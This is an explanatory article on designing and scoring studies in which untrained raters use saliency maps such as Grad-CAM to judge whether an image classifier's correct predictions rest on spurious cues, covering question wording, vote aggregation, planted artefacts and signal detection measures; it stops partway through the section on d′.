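# How people judge whether an image classifier's correct prediction is problematic: designing and scoring studies of saliency explanations with untrained raters

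## What makes a correct prediction problematic, and what can a saliency map show about it?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "horse", "car" or "aeroplane". Most are neural networks, which engineers train on large collections of labelled pictures. The network computes a score for each label. A function called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and the label with the largest number is the prediction. Engineers then report the classifier's accuracy, the share of unseen pictures it labels correctly.

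A *problematic correct prediction* has the right label but is based on something that should not decide the label. For example, a network might recognise horse pictures by a photographer's mark that happens to appear on them, rather than by the horse's head and legs. The prediction counts towards accuracy either way, but a network that relies on the mark makes errors when the mark is missing or appears on a picture of something else.

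Researchers often look for correct but problematic predictions with a *saliency map*, an overlay on the image marking the regions that contributed most to the prediction, according to an explanation method. They show raters the image, the label and the map, together called an *item*, and ask whether the reasoning looks acceptable. The raters are often students or crowd workers with no training in machine learning. How much their answers can reveal depends first on the map.

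### How Grad-CAM makes a map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced Grad-CAM, which became one of the most popular saliency methods. It works on convolutional neural networks, which pass a picture through layers of small filters. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer because its filters tend to respond to meaningful things, such as object parts, and its feature maps still preserve where in the picture each thing was.

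1. Run the picture through the network and take the raw score $y^c$ for the label of interest $c$, before softmax.
2. For every cell of every feature map $A^k$, compute the gradient of the score, meaning how fast the score would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over all the cells of each feature map, numbered $p = 1$ to $Z$, which gives one weight $w_k$ per map:

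$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p=1}^{Z} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_p}$$

4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results, and set every negative value to zero (the function ReLU does this), since negative cells probably belong to other labels:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k\Big)$$

5. Stretch the resulting grid to the size of the picture, colour it and lay it on top.

The grid is coarse. For VGG, a network common at the time, it has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a block 16 pixels across in a picture 224 pixels wide. This is why people in these studies see soft blobs. Each map is also specific to one label. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" highlights the cat, and the map for "boxer" highlights the dog.

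### The horse and the source tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example of a right answer for a wrong reason. The title refers to Hans, a horse that seemed to understand questions but took its cues from the questioner's face. The paper compares a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs. Both did very well at recognizing horses.

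The saliency maps, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, differed between the two classifiers. The neural network's map marked the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector classifier's map marked the lower left corner, where some photographs had a source tag, a watermark naming where the picture came from. About one fifth of the horse pictures had this tag, which was distinctive of that class. Nobody had noticed the tags because nobody had looked through all ten thousand photographs.

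The case is convincing because Lapuschkin and colleagues edited pictures to confirm what the map had only suggested, that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, that classifier's support for "horse" weakened sharply, while the neural network's barely changed. They then pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, and the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

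The neural network also relied on an irrelevant cue when it recognised some aeroplanes by the strip of padding that software adds to make a picture square, which for aeroplanes was usually plain blue. The researchers missed this when they inspected saliency maps for all 20 classes by hand, and found it only after they had software group the maps into clusters. People in a study who judge maps one at a time may miss such cues too. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) criticises most audits of this kind for going image by image and for assuming that a person can see the cue.

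### Core features, spurious features and the Reasonability Matrix

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) names two kinds of visual feature that a saliency map can highlight. A *core feature* is always part of the object that the label names. A *spurious feature* tends to occur with the object but isn't part of it, such as fingers in pictures of the class "band aid". With crowd workers' help, Singla and Feizi sorted features this way for 232 classes of ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, and then added noise to one kind of region or the other. For the class "drake", noise on any of the spurious features reduced a standard network's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on any of the core features reduced it by less than 5%.

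A spurious feature in the picture does not by itself make a prediction problematic. The PASCAL neural network received the same tagged horses as its rival and did not use the tag. The judgement has to concern the prediction, and for that Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment*, proposed the Reasonability Matrix. It crosses whether the label is accurate with whether the "attention", their word for the region that the map marks, is reasonable. The tagged horse pictures can illustrate all four cells:

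| | Reasonable attention | Unreasonable attention |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate prediction** | *Reasonable Accurate*: the map marks the horse's head and legs, and the label is "horse" | *Unreasonable Accurate*: the map marks the source tag, and the label is "horse" |
| **Inaccurate prediction** | *Reasonable Inaccurate*: the map marks the head and legs, and the label is "cow" | *Unreasonable Inaccurate*: the picture is a car with the tag pasted on, the map marks the tag, and the label is "horse" |

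Problematic correct predictions fall in the upper right cell, so an engineer who reviews only the errors never sees them. Gao and colleagues drew their own examples from a classifier that labels people as male or female. If the model correctly labels a man but the saliency map highlights his bicycle, the prediction goes in that cell. If the model labels him wrongly even though the map highlights his beard, the prediction counts as Reasonable Inaccurate.

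Their test for "reasonable" has two parts. The marked region must be enough for a person to work out the label, and it must contain no recognisable contextual object. A rater who applied this test literally would have to fail the map that Lapuschkin's group took as the sound one, because it marked the rider as well as the horse.

### Three questions in one answer

When a rater answers "unreasonable", that answer combines judgments on three separate questions: whether the map reflects what the network used, whether the marked region is relevant to the label, and whether relying on that region would matter when the classifier is in use.

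By looking at a saliency map, a person can settle only the question of relevance, and only if they have a standard to judge it against. Whether the map reflects the network is a question of *faithfulness*, which concerns the explanation method and the network and can't be seen in the map. Raters perceive *plausibility*, which is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person. Writing about language software, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers do harm when they conflate the two, and that faithfulness should be defined and measured separately, as a matter of degree.

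A saliency map can also fail to show how much a problem affects a classifier's performance in use. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes models trained to tell horses from zebras, with a watermark on a varying share of the training pictures. As that share rose beyond a quarter, the watermark's rank among important image segments moved only from about 2.3 to 1.5. Over the same range, the gap in accuracy between pictures with and without the watermark grew from 3.6 to 50 percentage points, by which point the model was relying on the watermark alone. A map that ranks the watermark near the top could therefore come from a classifier with a minor weakness or from a useless one.

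### How faithful are the maps?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests that a faithful method should pass. In the first, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top, and redrew the map each time. A map that explains what the network has learned should change as those weights are replaced. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

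Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which produces crisp, attractive outlines, did not pass both, and neither did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together. Their maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers scrambled. Adebayo and colleagues suggested that these methods act much like an edge detector, which traces sharp boundaries in a picture without using a classifier. The resulting outline of a bird can still look like a good reason to answer "bird". For some other methods, a numerical comparison showed that the map had changed, but the bird's shape was still easy to see after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers, so a person would have missed the change.

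These verdicts are less final now, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the weight test depends on the task and the pictures. On redesigned tasks, Guided Backpropagation passed too. Looking at a map is still a poor way to find out whether it has anything to do with the network, and this is the finding that matters for human raters.

Passing doesn't guarantee much either. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, found a flaw in Grad-CAM's averaging step. For example, a single feature map might have two cells with values 4 and 2 and gradients −1 and 3. In a network that ends in a single fully connected layer, a cell's contribution to the score is its value times its gradient, so the cells contribute −4 and 6. Grad-CAM instead multiplies both values by the average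 gradient, which is 1. It therefore draws the cells at 4 and 2, making the cell that lowered the label's score the brightest on the map.

HiResCAM, proposed as a replacement for Grad-CAM, multiplies each feature map by its gradients cell by cell instead of averaging the gradients first. The two methods give the same map when the network averages each feature map just before a single final layer, as the widely used ResNets do. So whether a Grad-CAM map deserves trust depends partly on which network it explains. Raters never learn this detail, but study reports should include it.

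### Plausible maps with bad reasons, odd maps with good ones

The averaging flaw can produce a sensible-looking map that hides a questionable reason for the prediction. In one example from Draelos and Carin, the Grad-CAM map for "potted plant" highlights only the plant, while the HiResCAM map shows that other parts of the scene also contributed to the prediction. A rater who saw only the Grad-CAM map would have no reason to judge the prediction problematic.

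A coarse map can also hide which cue the classifier used. Singla and Feizi show a feature's map that covers both a cougar and the wires in front of it. A second visualisation, which alters the picture to exaggerate whatever the feature responds to, brings out the wires. Other cues have no location. If a tint over the whole photograph reveals the label, the map may still highlight the object, and the rater will approve.

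The strongest recent evidence comes from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026). The researchers pasted small pictures of clothing onto unrelated backgrounds and added an irrelevant cue that matched the correct label in up to 95% of training pictures: a coloured patch in the corner, a particular type of background, or a colour cast. They then trained networks with various techniques meant to steer them towards the clothing, and measured both which parts of the pictures the saliency maps highlighted and how well the networks performed when the cue became random.

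Techniques that penalise the network for a map outside the object raised the share of the map's weight on the object by as much as 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy without the helpful cue by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures with everything but the object blanked out improved accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points, but improved the look of the maps less. In one patch experiment, a combination of techniques improved both the network and the maps, yet the maps became less faithful by the researchers' measure. The researchers interpret this to mean that training had shifted the map towards the object more than it had shifted what the network relied on.

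That measure deserves some caution because it relies on altering pixels and watching the output. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* that altered pictures are unlike anything the network has learned from, so its output can jump for that reason alone. The accuracy figures do not have this problem. The experiment's six explanation methods did not include Grad-CAM, but its result is compatible with an earlier one. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) found that moving maps towards regions that experts had marked did not correspond closely to better performance on new data.

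Raters can also mistake a sound prediction for a problematic one. A map may mark only a small patch of an animal, which looks odd but is sound if that patch is distinctive. Li and colleagues state that a good map need not cover the entire object. Grad-CAM can mark places that the network did not use, so if a map highlights the grass around a horse, the highlighting may be Grad-CAM's error and the prediction may be based on the horse.

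A saliency map that looks wrong can still be faithful to the model. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a set of lecture notes with working code, trains a small network to separate cats from cars after adding a white square to the corner of every car picture. The network scores 98% on test pictures with the square and 63% without it. Grad-CAM's peak falls inside the square in every marked picture, and in 92% of unmarked pictures it falls on the same corner, where there is nothing to see. A rater might well dismiss the maps for unmarked pictures as broken, but in this toy case, where the cue's location is known, they accurately show that the network relies on that corner.

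### When context is fair evidence

Whether a faithful saliency map that marks the background reveals a fault depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, calls a correlation spurious when it links the label to anything outside the set of features relevant to the task. Somebody has to choose that set, because the data do not determine it. The survey gives the example of sorting birds into waterbirds and landbirds. The lake behind a bird is spurious if the task is to sort the birds by their bodies, but if the task is to sort them by habitat, the lake is relevant and the bird's body is spurious.

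Researchers apply different standards for which correlations a model should use, often without stating them. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers and found four standards, with some papers using several. The most common, in 44% of papers, was that a model should use only correlations that hold up on new data. Relevance to the task came next at 36%, then avoiding harm at 28%, and using only what a person would use at 18%. Only 12 papers relied on the statistical definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal.

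Sometimes a correct prediction is problematic by every standard. Bell and Wang discuss a pneumonia detector that relied on a metal token, which technicians place on the patient when taking an X-ray, in slightly different positions at different hospitals. The token has no bearing on the lungs, relying on it fails at a new hospital, no physician would use it to diagnose pneumonia, and a patient could be harmed. Relying on the watermark in the horse images is about as problematic by these standards.

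Lapuschkin and colleagues also found that the Fisher vector classifier relied partly on wooden hurdles to identify horses. A hurdle is not part of a horse, so the prediction is problematic by the definition of a core feature. But hurdles may still help identify horses in new pictures, provided the pictures keep coming from riding events. A person looking at a blurred photograph would use them too, and it is hard to see whom that would harm. Two raters could therefore agree completely about what the map marks and still disagree about whether the prediction is problematic. Without instructions, an untrained rater probably asks "is that where I would have looked?", which is the standard that researchers use least.

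## What are raters asked, and how do their answers become a score?

The wording of a question can change the standard untrained raters use to judge a saliency map. Singla and Feizi discovered this in the early rounds of their crowd study. When they defined a spurious feature as one that could disappear without changing the object's label, workers marked a dog's limbs as spurious, because a dog is still recognisable without them. The researchers then asked instead whether a feature is part of the object, as limbs are.

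### Two yes-or-no questions

Gao and colleagues, who proposed the Reasonability Matrix, advise against asking outright whether a map is reasonable. For their gender classifier, they turned the two parts of their test into separate questions about the "focus area", the part of the picture that the map marks. In lightly corrected English, the questions are:

1. Does the focus area contain the details you need to classify the person's gender?
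2. Does the focus area contain unnecessary details that have nothing to do with classifying gender?

A map is reasonable only if the rater answers "yes" to question 1 and "no" to question 2.

The study used 5,000 photographs from Microsoft COCO, a public collection, and set aside two groups of 750. For one group, a single annotator answered both questions, found 232 maps unreasonable, and drew the areas that the faulty maps should have marked. The researchers used these drawings to retrain the model in several ways. They then recruited three people at a US public university to judge the other group. Each watched a 15-minute video about the two criteria, took a three-question quiz and judged 3,000 maps, one from each of four versions of the model for every picture. The majority answer counted, and three raters could not tie. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters and corrects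 for chance, was between 0.75 and 0.8 for each pair, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The baseline version, which did not learn from the drawings, labelled 616 of the 750 pictures correctly. The majority of raters found the map unreasonable for 310 of those 616, about half. The version that made the fullest use of the drawings labelled 622 correctly, and the majority found the map unreasonable for 104 of them. Accuracy rose by less than one percentage point, so, as in the clothing experiment, the maps may have improved more than the evidence the classifier used.

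The single annotator found 31% of maps unreasonable, while the three raters found 55% of the baseline's maps unreasonable. The pictures were different, and the training was slightly different. The three raters also saw each baseline map among maps from three improved versions, which may have made the baseline map look worse. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap, so neither percentage is a safe estimate of how often the model goes wrong.

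A second experiment, on a network with a built-in component for producing maps, shows the benefit of splitting the question. Retraining brought the network's maps closer to hand-drawn ones, raising the overlap (shared area divided by total area) from 0.19 to 0.29, but the share of maps that raters found reasonable fell from 23% to 6%. The separate answers explain the drop, because they show that the new maps covered more of the person but also more of everything else. Raters found enough detail in 725 of 750 maps before retraining and 739 after, but they found unnecessary detail in 576 before and 706 after.

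Nearly every map passed on question 1, so most verdicts depended on question 2, which is strict. A map fails if a soft blob spills from a man onto the edge of his bicycle, just as it does if it highlights only the bicycle. Other studies use a much more lenient threshold. *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning* (2025) tested a model that points to places in a picture as it reasons. It asked participants whether a blue circle overlapped the region that a sentence described, and told them to answer "yes" if any part of the region lay inside the circle. Every yes-or-no question has such a threshold, and raters need to know where it is.

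The questions also took more effort than Gao and colleagues expected. Nobody finished in a day, and the slowest participant needed a week.

### Part of the object, or something else?

Singla and Feizi left the word "reasonable" out and asked where the marked region lies. Each task had two panels. One described a class from ImageNet, with its names, a definition, Wikipedia links and three example photographs. The other presented a single "neural feature", a unit near the end of the network that responds to some visual pattern. Workers saw the five pictures that activated the unit most, out of those the network had assigned to the class. With them came heatmaps of where the unit responded, and altered copies that exaggerated the pattern. The workers then chose what the red region focused on:

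- the background of the main object, such as greenery behind a grasshopper
- some other object, such as the baby in a bassinet
- some part of the main object, such as a cat's whiskers

Workers also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote a reason. The researchers rejected short or generic reasons and paid a bonus for detailed ones. The reasons give some idea of how people worked, since they used "highlighted", the form's term for the heatmaps, more than 1,200 times and "amplified", its term for the exaggerated copies, only 29 times. The form had told workers they could ignore the copies unless the red region covered several objects.

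Five workers judged each of the study's 1,160 features, which came from 232 classes with five features each. The 205 participants were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They needed at least 1,000 earlier tasks and a 95% approval rate, and earned 10 cents per task, or about $8 an hour. The reported average of 5.66 tasks per worker is 1,160 divided by 205, which counts each feature only once. If every feature got five answers, the average worker gave about 28.

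A feature counted as spurious if at least three of the five workers placed it outside the main object. Votes for "background" and "other object" evidently counted together, since every feature was labelled either spurious or core. A feature with two votes for "other object", one for "background" and two for "main object" would thus be spurious. The confidence ratings did not affect the vote. The rule labelled 160 features spurious and 1,000 core. Of the 232 classes, 93 had at least one spurious feature, and all five features were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt".

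Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, applied the same procedure to the remaining 768 classes. Workers marked 468 of 3,840 features as spurious. For all 1,000 classes, the paper reports 630 spurious features out of 5,000, spread over 357 classes. This total is two higher than the sum of the counts from the two rounds.

The follow-up also tested whether a verdict based on five pictures applies to other pictures. Workers looked at 15 pictures per feature, drawn from the 260 in the class that activated it most, and judged whether the heatmaps all marked the same thing. A majority of workers confirmed this for 96% of the core features and 87% of the spurious ones. The labels for the remaining 13% of spurious features may not describe what the heatmaps mark in other pictures.

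These workers judged a feature across several images rather than individual predictions. They might mark a unit as spurious for "drake" because it responds to water, but the network could still have recognised a particular drake by its head. To call that prediction problematic, a researcher would also need to know how much the unit contributed to the image's "drake" score.

Whether a feature is core or spurious also depends on the label. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) shows a unit that responds to flowers, which are core for "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly". A spurious feature can still be fair evidence for the label, like the hurdles in the horse pictures. Singla and colleagues mention the flame of a match, which can be bright enough to hide the stick.

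*Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026) recruited 32 participants for two surveys. One used a version of the question for single images, "Does the highlighted region correspond to a meaningful part of the object: Burrito?" The instructions accept the whole object or any meaningful part of it, and rule out irrelevant background and unrelated objects. This question is quick to answer and leaves less to interpretation than "reasonable" does. But it has no clear answer when the region lies half on the burrito and half on the plate, a case that Gao's second question would have caught.

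### Agreement scales and star ratings

Yes-or-no answers don't record degree, so many studies use a scale. Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, showed 349 people handwritten digits with the labels a network had given them. They rated how strongly they agreed that each classification was correct and that it was reasonable, from 1 ("I disagree strongly") to 5 ("I agree strongly"). Some also saw an explanation, in the form of similar digits from the training data rather than a saliency map.

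Explanations made wrong labels seem slightly more correct, raising the mean correctness rating from 1.62 to 1.82 in one experiment and from 1.24 to 1.40 in the other. Reasonableness ratings showed no such consistent effect. Ford and colleagues suspect that people differ widely in what they take "reasonable" to mean. This matters because researchers would naturally use that word when asking about a problematic prediction.

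In the first experiment, raters scored correct labels about 4.7 out of 5 for correctness, with or without an explanation. Asking whether a prediction is correct would therefore reveal almost nothing in a study restricted to correct predictions. *InfoDisent* (2024) asked "What do you think about the model's prediction?", and participants answered by stating how confident they were that the model was right or wrong. This question has the same problem, because anyone who recognises the object in the image can answer it without looking at the saliency map.

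Some forms ask about different qualities separately. *LLEXICORP* (2025) asks whether it is reasonable for a visual concept to be present in the image, and then whether the concept is useful for understanding the prediction. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of software that detects hate speech, has raters score highlighted words from 1 to 5 for plausibility and again for faithfulness. For plausibility, a 5 means that the highlights closely match what a human would select, which a rater can judge. For faithfulness, the form asks whether the prediction would probably change without the highlighted words. The question is clear, but raters have to guess because they see only the text, the highlights and the label.

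A rating can also measure something other than what its name suggests. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim, 2022) describes a network trained to produce maps for blurred photographs that resemble the maps for sharp ones. In the paper's first user study, 32 crowd workers saw three maps side by side for each of ten labelled photographs and rated each map from one to ten stars for how well it represented the label. On blurred photographs, the map made from the sharp original averaged 7.83 stars. The new network's map averaged 6.00 to 7.21, depending on the blur, and an ordinary network's map of the blurred photograph averaged 3.05 to 4.98.

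Zhang and colleagues call this score "truthfulness", but they acknowledge that the lowest-rated map shows which parts of the blurred picture influenced the ordinary network's prediction. The highest-rated map explains the same network's prediction for the sharp picture instead. The star ratings therefore measured plausibility, and raters marked down a map for showing the network's actual behaviour.

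In the same study, before seeing any maps, participants also clicked the important cells of a five-by-five grid laid over the photograph. The researchers correlated those cells with each map. They preferred measures like this, which don't depend on opinions of the maps, because people tend to trust explanations too readily. Raters in *OpenVAM* (2026), which concerns predictions of where people look, similarly view an image for five seconds and identify the regions that stand out before scoring any rationale from 0 to 10.

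Some rating scales have a midpoint and others don't. Zhang and colleagues measured helpfulness on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3, where zero separates helpful from unhelpful. On heavily blurred pictures the new maps averaged 0.60 and the ordinary ones −0.49, so raters found only the new maps helpful on balance. A ten-star scale has no such dividing line. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020), participants predicted a classifier's output and rated their confidence on a four-point scale with no midpoint. Everyone had to lean one way, which makes the answers easier to count but records a leaning even for participants who have none.

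*Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods* (Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues, 2021) shows most clearly that the method people rate best depends on the question they are asked. It compared nine methods in three surveys, using raters who knew machine learning but had no experience with explanation methods. When raters had to pick the map for the true label from four candidates, Grad-CAM came first, with 43.9% correct against 25% for guessing. It came fourth when they rated on a five-point scale whether the maps justified a misclassification, and last when they rated consistency, meaning whether maps for several pictures of the same bird marked similar parts. FullGrad came first for consistency but second from last when raters had to pick the map.

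### Choosing between maps

Researchers who introduce a saliency method often show raters its maps next to those of older methods and ask which they prefer. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, compared a revised Grad-CAM with the original. Thirteen people with no knowledge of deep learning looked at 250 ImageNet pictures with their labels. For each picture, they chose the map that best described the object or answered "same", without knowing which method had produced which map. The researchers divided one point per picture in proportion to the votes, so a map that 5 of the 13 preferred received 0.38. Out of 250 points, Grad-CAM++ received 109.69, Grad-CAM 56.08, and "same" 84.23.

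Raters picked the map that described the object best. Among those who had a preference, about two thirds of the points went to the new method, Grad-CAM++. The paper concludes that Grad-CAM++ inspires greater trust in the model, but the raters did not report trust. Their preference also can't reflect any difference between models, because both maps explained the same predictions by the same network, VGG-16.

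Which of two saliency maps raters prefer doesn't show how good either map is, because they can prefer one even when both are poor. Judging the model by that preference can also hide the model's fault. Suppose a classifier recognises horses by a source tag, and one map marks the tag while the other marks the horse. A rater who must choose the map that best describes the horse will pick the second, even though the first exposed the problem.

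More options make the result harder to interpret. In *SS-CAM*, Wang, Naidu and colleagues (2020) showed ten people with no background in the field 250 pictures with six maps each, plus a "Not sure" option. One version of the new method got the most votes, with 20.60% of the 2,500 answers. The paper presents this as evidence of human trust. "Not sure" took 8.84%, so an even split of the rest would have given each map about 15%. Another version got 14.60%. Two similar maps may well split the votes of people who like that style, in which case the ranking depends on which other maps are shown.

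Comparing maps is more informative about models when the method stays the same and the model changes. In *AIM* (2025), 107 participants each compared 25 pairs of Grad-CAM maps, one from an ordinary network and one from a network modified to focus on the object. The participants clearly preferred the modified network's maps, but this doesn't show how many of the preferred maps a rater would have called acceptable.

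Instructions can narrow the grounds on which raters prefer one map to another. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) told participants to choose the one or two maps that best helped them understand the class, and to avoid regions too broad to be informative. This discourages raters from rewarding a large blob just because it covers the object, but it also means their answers partly repeat the researchers' own idea of a good map.

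Other choice questions have a right answer. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants looked at pictures with at least two objects and used the heatmap to name the one the model was focusing on. They then learned the answer and rated how well the map had worked. The naming task helps evaluate an explanation method by testing whether a map points to one label over another, but it does not test whether the model's reason is acceptable.

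### Letting raters say they can't tell

A rater who doesn't know how to answer has to guess or choose the middle of the scale if there is no other option, so a 3 might mean "somewhat problematic" or "no idea". Studies usually add an extra option, but its meaning varies. In the Grad-CAM++ study, "same" was a judgement about two maps and received a third of the points. In the SS-CAM study, "not sure" was for people who could not tell the maps apart. In *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning*, "unsure" was for ambiguous sentences and regions that nobody could clearly judge, and the researchers left those answers out of the scores.

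Leaving answers out changes the denominator of a percentage, so a report should give the percentage both with and without them. If two of five raters answer "problematic", one answers "acceptable" and two are unsure, 67% of those who decided found a problem, but 40% of all raters did.

Raters also differ in how readily they use the option. In *Plausible Is Not Proven* (2026), which tests explanations for errors in estimating depth from a single picture, one rater chose "other / cannot tell" nine times and another never did. Both raters co-authored the study, so unfamiliarity with the task probably does not explain the difference. Because the label combines two answers, the count does not show whether the first rater had something else in mind or could not decide.

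### From several answers to one verdict

When several people rate the same item, researchers need a rule for combining their answers. The *mean* is the sum of the answers divided by their number, and using it assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. The *median* is the middle answer after sorting, and it requires only that the answers can be ordered. A *majority* rule requires that more than half the raters gave a certain answer, and a *supermajority* rule requires a larger share, such as four out of five.

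The rules can disagree. Suppose five raters judge whether a prediction is problematic, from 1 ("clearly acceptable") to 5 ("clearly problematic"), with 3 as the midpoint:

| Answers | Mean | Median | Raters who chose 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 3, 2, 1 | 3.2 | 3 | 2 of 5 |
| 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 | 3.2 | 4 | 3 of 5 |
| 4, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.2 | 3 | 1 of 5 |

A rule that flags every item with a mean above 3 flags all three rows, while a majority rule flags only the middle one. In the top row the raters are split: two are certain of a problem, two see little or none, and the two 5s pull the mean above the midpoint. If the researcher drops the neutral answer, the vote is tied. In the bottom row hardly any of the raters have an opinion. An engineer looking for predictions to inspect might sensibly flag the top row anyway, since an unnecessary check takes little time. Someone reporting what share of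 a model's correct predictions are problematic should not count the top row as problematic.

Published means can hide the same differences. In the survey by Samuel and colleagues on misclassifications, mean ratings for the nine methods ranged from 3.11 to 3.38, with standard deviations above 1 for every method. Answers were spread over much of the scale, so an average near "neither agree nor disagree" does not mean that most people chose it. The point-sharing in the Grad-CAM++ study has a similar drawback, because a total of about 110 out of 250 could come from unanimous votes on 110 pictures or from 44% of the votes on every picture.

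A supermajority rule separates clear items from contested ones, but less sharply than it may seem, because raters can agree by chance. In *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments* (2018), 16 people answered each of 8,400 questions about which of two maps was better. The maps predicted where people look rather than explaining a classifier. At least 10 of the 16 agreed on 79.5% of the questions, and the researchers classed the rest as ambiguous. But if all 16 had chosen at random, at least 10 would still have agreed about 45% of the time. With five raters choosing at random between two options, four or more agree 37.5% of the time.

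Forms with two questions raise a further difficulty, because the result can depend on when the vote takes place. Suppose three raters answer Gao's questions about one map:

| Rater | Enough detail? | Unnecessary detail? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Reasonable |
| B | Yes | Yes | Unreasonable |
| C | No | No | Unreasonable |

Two of the three raters find enough detail in the map, and two find nothing unnecessary, so a majority vote on each question makes the map reasonable. But a vote on the raters' own overall verdicts makes it unreasonable, by two to one. Researchers who use such a form should choose which vote to use before they see the answers, and report their choice.

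## Can untrained people spot a wrong reason when the truth is known?

To check whether the raters' verdict is correct, which no voting rule can show, researchers need predictions whose basis they already know. They get them by adding a misleading cue, called a *planted artefact*, to the training pictures. In the full design, they train one network on pictures where the artefact appears mainly with certain labels, so that learning it is useful, and a second on pictures where it appears equally often with every label and is useless. They edit pictures to confirm that only the first network relies on the artefact, then show people explanations from both networks and see whether they can tell the difference.

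### The husky and the wolf

The design comes from a small experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced the explanation method LIME. LIME hides many different combinations of parts of a picture, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to the results to find the parts that mattered most.

The researchers used 20 pictures to train a classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose the pictures so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

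The 27 participants were graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, so they were not untrained raters. They saw ten predictions, eight correct. The classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same pictures with LIME explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

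Some of that improvement may come from a second look at the same pictures, since everyone saw the explanations last. Some students also worked out the cue from the two errors before they had seen any explanation, and raters would not have that help in a study restricted to correct predictions. A bigger weakness is the lack of a sound classifier for comparison, because a student who distrusted every classifier and always blamed the background would have got a perfect score.

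In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues compared two text classifiers. Both sorted messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, but one had learned from headers and author names that gave the answer away. That classifier was more accurate on messages from the same source (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on text from other websites (57.3% against 69.0%). Crowd workers who saw both classifiers' explanations side by side were good at picking the one that would work better in the real world. Their task was easier than rating single items, though, because they only had to decide which classifier was better, not whether either was bad enough to reject.

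*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a much larger project, with 1,150 crowd workers, that reuses the husky and wolf idea. Participants predicted the classifier's answers, which tests understanding more directly than a question about trust. One control group saw uninformative explanations, in case any extra picture makes people pay more attention. This group predicted the classifier's answers less accurately than people who saw no explanation.

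### Hits, false alarms and d′

When a study includes both kinds of network, researchers can measure two rates. The *hit rate* $H$ is the share of artefact-based predictions that raters flag. The *false-alarm rate* $F$ is the share of the other predictions that they flag. The hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a rater who flags every prediction has a hit rate of 1.

Signal detection theory combines the two into a sensitivity index called $d'$ ("d prime"). The theory assumes that each item leaves the rater with some degree of suspicion, and that the rater flags the item when suspicion passes a personal threshold. Suspicion varies from item to item along a bell curve. There is one curve for artefact-based predictions and another, of the same width, for the rest. The index is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations:

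$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For a rater with 80% hits and 40% false alarms, $z(0.80)$ is 0.84, because 80% of the curve lies below that point, and $z(0.40)$ is −0.25. So $d'$ is 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09, or about 1.1. Moving the threshold changes both rates but leaves the distance between the curves as it was:

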